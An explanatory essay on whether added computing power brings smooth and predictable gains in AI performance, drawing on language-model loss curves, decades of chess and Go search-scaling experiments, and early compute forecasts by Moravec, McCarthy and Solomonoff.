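# Whether more computing power brings smooth and predictable gains in AI performance

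## What does it mean for performance to improve smoothly and predictably with compute?

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer system does. Since long before today's systems existed, people in artificial intelligence have argued that performance rises with compute in a regular way. On this view, a chess program run on a faster machine, or a language model trained with more calculation, improves by an amount that could have been worked out beforehand. Large investments now depend on this idea. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bet that computing power will remain important. The report also considers it hard to predict whether AI will keep improving as quickly as it recently has.

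Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Compute here means the total number of FLOP, not the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise, which is a speed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained language models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, in what they describe as a small-scale experiment. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two million times as much.

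Training compute is the calculation that goes into producing a model, and inference compute is the calculation that the finished system performs each time it answers a question or chooses a move. A traditional chess engine, which searches through possible continuations by rules its programmers wrote, needs little or no training, so a faster computer helps it almost entirely at inference. A language model uses both kinds of compute. Developers now let language models work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling and credit with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The returns to compute are the improvement in performance when compute rises and everything else stays the same, and they may differ between training and inference.

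### Measuring performance: loss and Elo

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The standard measure of success at this stage is the loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, its penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, which is 1.39. The penalty would be 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1. The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these penalties over a long stretch of text that the model has not seen, and a lower loss is better.

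OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text. A token to which the model assigns a probability of one in four takes two bits.

Loss can be measured precisely, but its value depends on the text and on how that text is split into tokens. If one company splits the same page into longer tokens than another, its model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token is higher even though the model may be no worse. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, lists this among the obvious problems with comparing losses between model families. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), when Anthropic published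 its own loss curve beside OpenAI's in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned that only the shapes of the two curves were comparable.

For games there is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It turns a difference in rating between two players into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player leads by D points, the usual formula for the expected score is

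E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), comes from a slightly different curve. It gives 92% for a lead of 400, but also gives 64% for a lead of 100. The forecasts depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would not change them. FIDE calls the scale "arbitrary" in its regulations.

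### Three shapes of improvement

Most arguments about returns to compute depend on the shape of the curve relating compute to performance. In a logarithmic relation, multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to performance, while in a power law it multiplies the result by a fixed factor. An S-shaped curve starts near a floor, climbs, and levels off under a ceiling, as any percentage score must because it can't exceed 100%.

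A hypothetical example shows how close these three can be. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points each time its compute doubles, and it plays many games at each compute level against an opponent that never changes. Each row below has four times the compute of the row above.

| Compute | Elo lead over the opponent | Expected score | Points won per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −800 | 1% | 0.01 |
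| 4 | −600 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 16 | −400 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 64 | −200 | 24% | 0.32 |
| 256 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | +200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 4,096 | +400 | 91% | 10 |
| 16,384 | +600 | 97% | 32 |
| 65,536 | +800 | 99% | 100 |

The three columns describe the same games, but each follows a different curve as compute increases. Elo grows logarithmically, since each row adds 200 points. The last column follows a power law, since each row multiplies it by about 3.2. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve.

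The shape of the curves also depends on the axes. Equal distances represent equal additions on an ordinary axis and equal multiplications on a logarithmic one. On ordinary axes, the Elo column rises steeply and then flattens, though it never quite stops rising. If compute is on a logarithmic axis, it becomes a straight line. The power law is straight only when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of the line is then its exponent. The expected score forms an S when only compute is on a logarithmic axis. On ordinary axes, its climb from 1% to 50% takes up the first 0.4% of the plot's width, so it looks something like a sudden leap followed by a long plateau.

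Power laws with small exponents fit the losses of neural networks well. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. To halve the loss, compute must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million. A model that starts with a loss of 2.00 gets to 1.78 with ten times the compute, 1.59 with a hundred times and 1.42 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute cut shrinks as the loss falls.

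Over a short range, this power law is easy to mistake for a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.78, subtracting the same amount for the next tenfold increase gives a forecast of 1.57, close to the true 1.59. At a million times the original compute, the same method gives about 0.7, while the power law gives 1.00. After a few more tenfold increases, it gives a loss below zero, which is impossible.

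### Smooth, predictable, large

"Scaling works" can mean that returns are smooth, predictable or large, and people often treat these as one claim. Returns are smooth if performance improves without jumps or flat stretches as compute rises. They are predictable if measurements on smaller systems allow a correct forecast for a larger one. They are large if the improvement is worth what it costs, which depends on prices and on how someone would use the improvement, and the curve shows neither. The loss in the example above is perfectly smooth and predictable, but two people who agree about every point on the graph could still disagree about whether an 11% cut justifies a tenfold bill.

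Smoothness does not guarantee predictability either. Suppose a forecaster has seen only the invented program's first three expected scores, which are 1%, 3% and 9%. Because the scores roughly triple each time, the forecaster predicts 27%, 81% and 243% for the next three, but the true values are 24%, 50% and 76%. The program improved smoothly, and the forecaster was wrong because he used the wrong formula. A straight line fitted to Elo ratings instead of percentages would have given the right answer.

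Performance can also be predictable without being smooth. For example, a program might solve puzzles by brute-force search, where every solution is exactly twenty moves deep and each extra move triples the work. It would solve nothing until it had enough compute to search about 3.5 billion positions, and then it would solve every puzzle. Anyone who knew the depth of the solutions and had timed the program at five and ten moves could predict how much compute it would need to make this jump.

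Predictability also depends on what is being forecast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, as saying of OpenAI's published losses that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level. Both can be right, because general strength may be predictable even when the arrival of a given skill is not.

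### The choice of units

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, a remark reprinted on the web page *llm progress*. This doesn't fully specify the shape of the relationship, because intelligence has no agreed unit. On a scale where each of Altman's steps counts as ten times the one before, the same facts can show intelligence rising in proportion to resources, or faster. Most scales of ability have this problem far more than length or mass do. A test may reliably show that one system is better than another without showing whether the gap between them is bigger than the gap between two other systems.

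The smoothness of a performance curve doesn't depend entirely on the choice of scale. Changing the scale can bend a straight line or straighten a bent one, but a true jump remains a jump and a flat stretch remains flat, as long as the new scale keeps different values distinct and introduces no breaks of its own. The scale does affect steepness, and with measurements at only a few sizes, a steep climb looks the same as a jump. Cruder measures obscure more, because a test that records only "solved" or "not solved" discards the gradual progress of a system that is getting closer to a solution.

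Averaging loss over many examples can hide abrupt changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual examples during training that often don't appear in the aggregate curve.

Two reasonable measures may even disagree about which system is better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its later model o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability, although their pretraining losses are about equal. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should indicate a stronger model, but it scores only 137 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The measures differ because pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted using rewards for good attempts. o3 gained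 much of its ability at that stage. Changing the spacing of either scale would not resolve the disagreement, because the two measures rank the same models in a different order.

### Experiments and trends over time

Measuring returns to compute directly means training several models, or running one program at several settings, while varying only the compute. Many of the best-known graphs of AI progress instead plot successive systems by release date, and developers have usually changed their methods, data and budget between releases.

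OpenAI's loss curve, which Pachocki published in November 2026, is of this second sort. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The graph leaves out compute, so it cannot show whether the returns to compute improved. Raschka wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused computing capacity more or less at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but if it did, the returns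 to compute could have been the same throughout.

The other influences are large enough to matter. Patel and Han held training compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP and combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved benchmark results as much as multiplying compute by 12.0 would have, and better recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7. At this small scale, then, benchmark results would have risen substantially over time with no increase in compute. Ivanov made a similar comparison in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, holding loss fixed instead of compute. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose about half as fast at a fixed loss as they did at the frontier.

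Like a rising trend, a flat one can mislead readers about the effect of compute. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. This may not mean that extra compute stopped helping. If gw is right that OpenAI was failing to scale up its pretraining in those years, the flat stretch doesn't show what more compute would have done.

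## How did game-playing programs improve as their search got faster?

Chess programs allow a controlled test of the effect of inference compute, which graphs of successive models do not provide. A programmer can play two copies of the same program against each other and let one search further, so that the players differ only in inference compute. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, did this in the late 1970s with his chess machine Belle, and others have repeated it with stronger programs ever since.

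### How a chess program searches

A chess program starts from the current position and lists every legal move, of which there are 20 at the start of a game and often 30 or more in the middle. It then lists every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on, which produces a tree of positions. A ply is one move by one player, so a program that considers its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move is searching three plies deep.

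This tree is too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. A simple one counts the pieces and adjusts for things like an exposed king. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will pick the highest-scoring move on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest-scoring move on theirs. Suppose one move wins a pawn but allows a reply that wins a knight, while another keeps the material level. A program that searches one ply takes the pawn, but one that searches two plies finds the reply and keeps the material level.

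With b legal moves in every position, a search of d plies ends in b^d positions. If b is 30, there are 810,000 positions at four plies and 729 million at six. Programs avoid much of this work through alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. At best, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5 instead of 30. Programmers call this multiplier the effective branching factor. Search time is roughly proportional to the number of positions visited, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* explains, so it also grows exponentially with depth.

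### From plies to doublings

Because depth costs exponentially more, a constant gain per ply implies a constant gain per doubling of speed. Let N be the number of positions a program visits and b its effective branching factor. Then N = b^d, and the depth is

d = log₂N / log₂b

If every ply adds g rating points to some starting rating R₀, the program's rating is

R = R₀ + (g / log₂b) × log₂N

Doubling N raises log₂N by one, so each doubling adds g / log₂b points. Thompson used a gain (g) of about 250 points per ply and a branching factor (b) of 5.5. Since log₂5.5 is about 2.46, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings, and each doubling adds about 100 points. Monty Newborn, another computer chess researcher, had suggested the same figure after comparing how many positions various programs searched with how well they did in tournaments.

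According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle went from searching 200 positions a second as pure software to about 160,000 with special hardware. That 800-fold speedup, or 9.6 doublings, let it search a little under four plies deeper. By the rule of 100 points per doubling, it should have added about 960 points to Belle's rating.

The rule holds only while g and b stay constant. If an extra ply improves play less at greater depth, or requires less computation, the gain per doubling also changes.

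### Belle against itself

In Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, each version of Belle played twenty games against a version that searched one ply deeper, for depths from three to eight. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply, according to Heinz's table of early experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000). Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon then ran a larger tournament, in which versions searching four to nine plies all played each other in twenty-game matches. The average gain over these 300 games was 217 rating points per ply.

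Condon and Thompson noticed that ratings followed Newborn's rule between four and six plies, then rose more slowly than it predicted. In a 2005 interview, Thompson called the curve "asymptotic" but said programs of the early 1980s were still on its steep part, so nobody could tell where it would level off.

Twenty games are too few to show whether the gain from an extra ply shrinks as the search deepens. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of that score is about √(w(1 − w)/n). The five-ply version scored 14.5 points out of 20, or 72.5%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 95% range therefore runs from 53% to 92%, which corresponds to a lead of about 20 to 426 rating points. With a range that wide, the gain could easily have halved between four plies and nine without the results showing it.

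Later experimenters mostly had the same problem. The programs Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk gained between 195 and 228 points per ply in self-play, and Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed over nine doublings. The Turk's results hinted at rising returns beyond six plies. Heinz re-analysed all of these matches, found none of the differences statistically reliable, and estimated that a test for diminishing returns would need at least 1,000 games per match.

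### The gain per ply shrinks

Heinz then ran such a test with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program of the time. The right-hand column of this table shows the deeper version's wins divided by its losses.

| Depths in plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 4.4 |
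| 9 v 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 4.0 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 4.1 |
| 11 v 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 3.8 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 3.0 |

The gain from searching one more ply halved between depths of seven and twelve plies. Heinz found with 95% confidence that plies nine to twelve added less than plies six to eight, and Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for this than Heinz had. The decline was gradual, with no depth at which extra search suddenly stopped helping.

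Doublings of thinking time show the same pattern over a longer range. In *Doubling of time control*, Andreas Strangmüller, who posts as fastgm, had the program Komodo 9.3 play itself in eight matches of 3,000 games each. One copy always had twice the other's time, and the longer time rose from 20 seconds a game in the first match to about 43 minutes in the last. The doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

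This curve is smooth, but people who extrapolated such curves got very different answers. Another participant in the thread fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve, to the Komodo results. When he assumed that the score could reach 100%, the curve overshot the total gain after eight doublings by 195 points. When he estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve stayed within about 20 points of the results everywhere, and it implied that the next four doublings would add only 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. Under that fit, Komodo could never gain more than about 863 points over its starting level, however long it searched.

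Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* proposed a rule of thumb in which gains shrink much more slowly. The gain from a doubling is about 18,100/(ln N)², where N is the number of positions searched per move. For the program Houdini 3, going from 2,000 positions to 4,000 brought 303 points, and going from about 2 million to 4 million brought 79. The formula gives 313 and 86. Under this rule, the gain from a doubling at 2 million positions takes nearly nine further doublings to halve, while under the Gompertz curve the gain from a doubling falls to a third within two. The two formulas describe different programs, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Both fit past measurements well, but only the Gompertz curve implies that more search will soon stop helping.

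Shorter extrapolations have been more accurate. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, one participant predicted that a doubling, then worth around 70 Elo points, would be worth 50 in 2017, although he had bet on 45. Ed Schröder, the author of the chess program Rebel, later tested Stockfish 9, released in February 2018. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a doubling added between 45 and 52 points from starting times of 5 to 20 minutes for 40 moves. Those matches had only 100 or 200 games each, so the agreement may be partly luck. The same program gained 109 points when the starting time was 15 seconds for 40 moves, so a figure for Elo per doubling means little without the starting speed.

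### Draws and the rating scale

Much of the decline comes from draws. In Heinz's matches, the deeper version of Fritz lost about as often at twelve plies as at eight, but it won less often. If draws are left out, its ratio of wins to losses corresponds to a lead of about 250 Elo points at six plies and 191 at twelve. That lead fell by roughly a quarter, while the ordinary Elo gain, which counts draws, fell by almost half. Two players who both make few losing mistakes will mostly draw, so the score barely reflects the difference in their strength.

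More recent tests separate the two effects more cleanly. The developers of Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest, publish many of their measurements in Stockfish's *Useful data*. In one set of matches, Stockfish 17 played the older Stockfish 14 while the older version got more and more time. Some games began from ordinary balanced openings, and others from lopsided ones that favour one side and so produce fewer draws. The versions played each opening twice with colours reversed. Besides Elo, the developers calculated a score from the ratio of won pairs to lost pairs, which largely ignores pairs that end level. These are Stockfish 14's gains from one doubling of its time:

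| Time per game | Openings | Gain in Elo | Gain on the pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 seconds | lopsided | 59 | 57 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | balanced | 26 | 61 |
| 4 to 8 minutes | lopsided | 42 | 48 |
| 4 to 8 minutes | balanced | 12 | 53 |

The two scales have different units, so figures can be compared only within a column. In ordinary Elo, the gain from a doubling depends heavily on the openings, and in balanced games it falls by more than half as the time per game grows. On the pair score, the openings hardly matter, and the gain falls by only about 15%. In the longest balanced matches, 92% of pairs ended level.

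Blass (2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, which is nearly true for long games from normal openings. Games from lopsided openings show that the extra search still finds better moves. Stockfish's developers found that a 20% difference in thinking time was worth between 28 and 39 points in every version they tested from Stockfish 5 to 17.1, so a stronger program does not necessarily benefit less from extra time. Which scale is better depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to win tournaments cares about the draws.

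### Do deeper searches stop changing the move?

A chess program that has already searched many plies can still change its preferred move when it searches one ply deeper. In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and recorded how often each new ply changed the preferred move. Heinz reports that the rate stayed at around 15% to 17% between 9 and 14 plies. His own program, DarkThought, still changed its preferred move about 15% of the time at 16 plies. If each extra ply still adds less playing strength than the one before, these changes must matter less on average. For example, a program may switch between two moves that both hold the draw, which doesn't improve the result.

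Before Heinz's experiment, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997) that returns were already diminishing but that the programs' blunders hid this. They argued that programs searching up to nine plies made so many mistakes that a version searching one ply deeper could always exploit many of them, which kept its score near 80%. Heinz did not think their statistics proved this, though the Fritz results fit their prediction. Guid and Bratko later had three programs analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that how strongly returns diminish depends on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function.

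### A ply is no longer what it was

Comparing gains per ply across decades is misleading because modern programs search very selectively. They cut off unpromising lines early and follow forcing ones further, so "depth 20" no longer means that the program has looked at everything 20 plies ahead. In a search from the starting position, Stockfish 17 visited about 630,000 positions to reach depth 20 and 6.3 million to reach depth 30, or 26% more work for each extra ply, compared with 450% more for Belle. Doubling Komodo's time let it search about 1.8 plies deeper, whereas doubling Belle's would have added only 0.4.

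In the Stockfish developers' tests, the eighteenth ply adds about 52 points, far less than Belle's 250, but it also takes far less computation. Selective search also changes how the gain from each ply varies with depth. In Schröder's tests, Stockfish 9 gained only 23 points from its second ply, 254 from its ninth, and mostly around 30 from each ply beyond the twentieth. His own older program ProDeo, which prunes less, gained 429 points from its second ply and progressively less from each later one. At very shallow depths, Stockfish skips so many moves that ProDeo beats it at equal depth, although Stockfish is much stronger in real games. Measuring gains per doubling of search time or positions searched avoids this problem, because it accounts for how much computation the search uses.

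### Self-play exaggerates

Nearly all the figures so far come from programs playing themselves. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, discussed a much lower estimate based on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose testers play many different programs against each other on different computers. His explanation is that when a program plays a copy of itself, the one that searches deeper sees everything the other sees "and then a little bit more", whereas an unrelated opponent has different strengths and weaknesses, so seeing slightly further wins fewer games against it. He guessed that the gain against humans would be smaller still.

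Hippke, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, directly measures the exaggeration, though by comparing versions of a program rather than speeds. Stockfish's own tests put version 13 ahead of version 3 by 631 points, but a rating list with many different programs put the gap at 379.

This inflation can explain why one tester reports a gain of 100 points per doubling and another reports 35, but not, by itself, why the gain shrinks within a single self-play experiment such as Heinz's, where the kind of opponent never changes.

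### Faster hardware or better software?

The rating of the best program on the SSDF's list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump that put the list ten or more years ahead of its trend. The largest notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress. It came when testers moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared. The list therefore combines the effects of hardware and software, as do graphs of language models by release date.

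Hippke tried to separate the effects of compute and better algorithms. He originally planned to run Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current Stockfish, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the result could not show how large the gap was. Hippke therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, the speed of a good home processor running Stockfish rose roughly eightfold, from about 10 million positions a second to 78 million. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. With eight times as much, it gained 189 points, which is 50% of the gap on the mixed rating list and 30% of the gap in self-play. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress and better algorithms explained the rest.

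That division probably overstates hardware's share. The rating list compares the two versions on equal hardware, so its 379-point gap includes no hardware progress. The total advance between 2013 and 2021 is the software gap plus the hardware gain. If the hardware gain is 189 points, hardware accounts for 189 of 568 points, or a third. With the self-play gap, it accounts for 189 of 820, or 23%. Measured in doublings, three came from hardware and five from software, so hardware's share is 38%.

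There are other reasons for caution. Hippke tested only very fast games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke also used extra thinking time to imitate the hardware gain, although part of that gain came from additional processor cores. In an older test by Stockfish's developers, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, while eight parallel threads added only 179. Some of the "software" progress also came from computing power, because Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network for evaluating positions, which its developers had to train.

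The amount of compute that better software saves also depends on how much compute it runs on. At about ten seconds a game, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well, and at a minute a game it needs about sixteen times as much. The newer version's lead in rating points does not grow, but each doubling of time adds fewer points in the longer games, so Stockfish 14 needs more doublings to close the gap.

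### Sampling games in Go

Go was a harder problem for this kind of search. A full-size board has 361 points on which to place the first stone, and programmers could not write a quick, reliable evaluation function for the middle of a game. From 2006 the leading programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a position's value by playing many simulated games from it to the end. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree built so far. At every step the program chooses the move with the highest value of

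w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of simulations that included the move, w is the number of those that ended in a win, N is the number of simulations that passed through the position, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the program has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the known tree, the program adds a new position to the tree, plays the rest of the game with quick, partly random moves, and updates the counts along the path.

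More compute allows more simulations, and part of the benefit is a less noisy estimate of each move's winning rate. If a move wins half of 1,000 independent simulations, the standard error of its estimated winning rate is 1.6 percentage points. Halving that to 0.8 takes 4,000 simulations, and halving it again takes 16,000. If noise were the only problem, returns would soon be very small. But quick random play also misjudges positions in a consistent way, and repeating it does not remove that error. Extra simulations reduce the error by deepening the search tree, which replaces more and more of the random moves with ones the program has compared. The number of rating points gained per doubling depends on how bad the random play was to begin with.

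Go has no draws under the usual scoring rules, so draws cannot hide better play as they do in chess. The gain from extra time still varies between programs. In *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*, xela's amateur comparison of later Go programs with neural networks, small networks beat larger ones in fast games. xela expected the larger ones to catch up in slower games, and modelled each program with one number for its strength with minimal thinking time and another for how much it improves with more.

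## Who expected returns to compute before deep learning, and were they right?

Thompson's matches measured the returns to compute in a single game. A few years earlier Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford who worked on robot vision, had argued that a shortage of compute was holding back AI as a whole. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared AI to early aviation, where flight was very hard with a weak engine and fairly easy with a strong one. He believed researchers were searching for clever programs that needed little computation, often with no evidence that such programs existed. With faster machines, he thought, they could try crude methods first, then refine the ones that worked.

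### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began by estimating how much computing a nervous system does. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated vision as work on a million-point image. He judged the visual cortex to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as detecting edges. At ten images a second, the cortex would therefore perform 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, would have taken 160 seconds for each, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and estimated that this equalled the computing power of about a million PDP-10s.

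He estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine almost as powerful as a PDP-10, and predicted that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of a human brain by 1986.

Moravec had expected the price of computing to fall much faster than it did. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the price of one MIPS (a million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a PDP-10) as $1,000 in 1990. A million dollars then bought about 1,000 MIPS, a thousandth of what he had expected it to buy in 1986.

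The 1998 paper repeats the calculation with the retina, where robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million edge and motion signals, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to compute one such signal:

10⁶ signals × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec reasoned that if 1,000 MIPS could match the retina, then matching the brain, which has about 100,000 times the volume, should take 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

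Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS when it played chess. This was a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so almost any result would have passed the check.

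Other methods gave very different answers. Anders Sandberg, replying in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. His own rough estimate, from the signals passing between groups of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, but if computing power doubles every year, as Moravec believed it then did, computers would reach the highest only about 13 years after the lowest. Forecasts of this kind can therefore give similar dates even when the biology behind them is very uncertain.

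### Was speed the missing ingredient?

John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory where Moravec worked, answered the essay within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also argued that if speed were the only obstacle, a slow computer could still do the job slowly. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 needed only 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process one picture fully, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A brute-force solution to vision should therefore have been demonstrable already.

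This was a good objection, but both men had left out the computation needed for learning. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep-learning boom, needs about 1.5 billion operations to classify a picture. At a million operations a second, a PDP-10 with enough memory could have done that in 25 minutes. Training AlexNet required about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same machine about 16,000 years. McCarthy was right that the computer could have run a good vision program, but nobody could have used it to train one.

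By 1998 Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large sets of training examples and copy the results into every robot. Developers now work in much the same way, but he underestimated the scale. A computer running at 100 million MIPS would take more than 6,000 years to perform GPT-4's estimated training computation, and one a thousand times faster would still take six.

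Moravec also attributed the field's slow progress to a lack of growth in the computing power available to AI programs. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people, and their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec's examples came from fields that many researchers had avoided because computing speed seemed to limit them. In other fields the limit might be how much knowledge the programs contained, and faster hardware might not help.

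Moravec replied that compute set the pace of AI progress "under current circumstances". He conceded that ten researchers with enormous computers could not do enough trial and error to build human-level AI quickly. Hanson said that a complete model would need a formula for the rate of progress given the researchers and the machines, but neither man supplied one.

### Solomonoff's equations and Kurzweil's curve

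Ray Solomonoff, who had helped found the mathematical theory of learning from data, did write down equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled what would happen once machines could do computer science. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. If people spend money on machines at a constant rate R, then

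dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The second equation makes hardware improve faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Dividing the first equation by the second relates x to c, and substituting the result gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because growth depends on the square of c, c reaches infinity in a finite time, about 11 years if R is 0.1. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

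He estimated that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and expected the price to fall a thousandfold in forty years. Ten thousand machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 million in 2025. The explosive phase also required a general theory of problem solving, which he called the most critical bottleneck. He admitted that he couldn't forecast when it would arrive and gave a range of 1 to 50 years.

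The second equation fits the evidence poorly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If hardware improved in proportion to the number of researchers, the additional researchers should have made the doublings far more frequent.

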